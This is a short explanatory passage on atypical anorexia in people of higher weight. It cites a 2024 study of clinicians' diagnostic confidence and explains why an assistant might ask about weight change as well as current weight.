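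A heavier user who tells an assistant "my doctor is pleased with my progress" may be telling the truth and still be ill. Their change in weight could be more informative than their current weight. In *Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa*, Beard, Wade and Waller (2024) gave 67 clinicians descriptions of patients with similar eating behaviour and thoughts about food. For patients with a high current weight, the clinicians' average confidence in a diagnosis of atypical anorexia rose from 25% when the patient had lost no weight to 65% when the patient had lost the most. An assistant that knows only a user's current BMI can ask how quickly they lost weight and whether they have felt faint.
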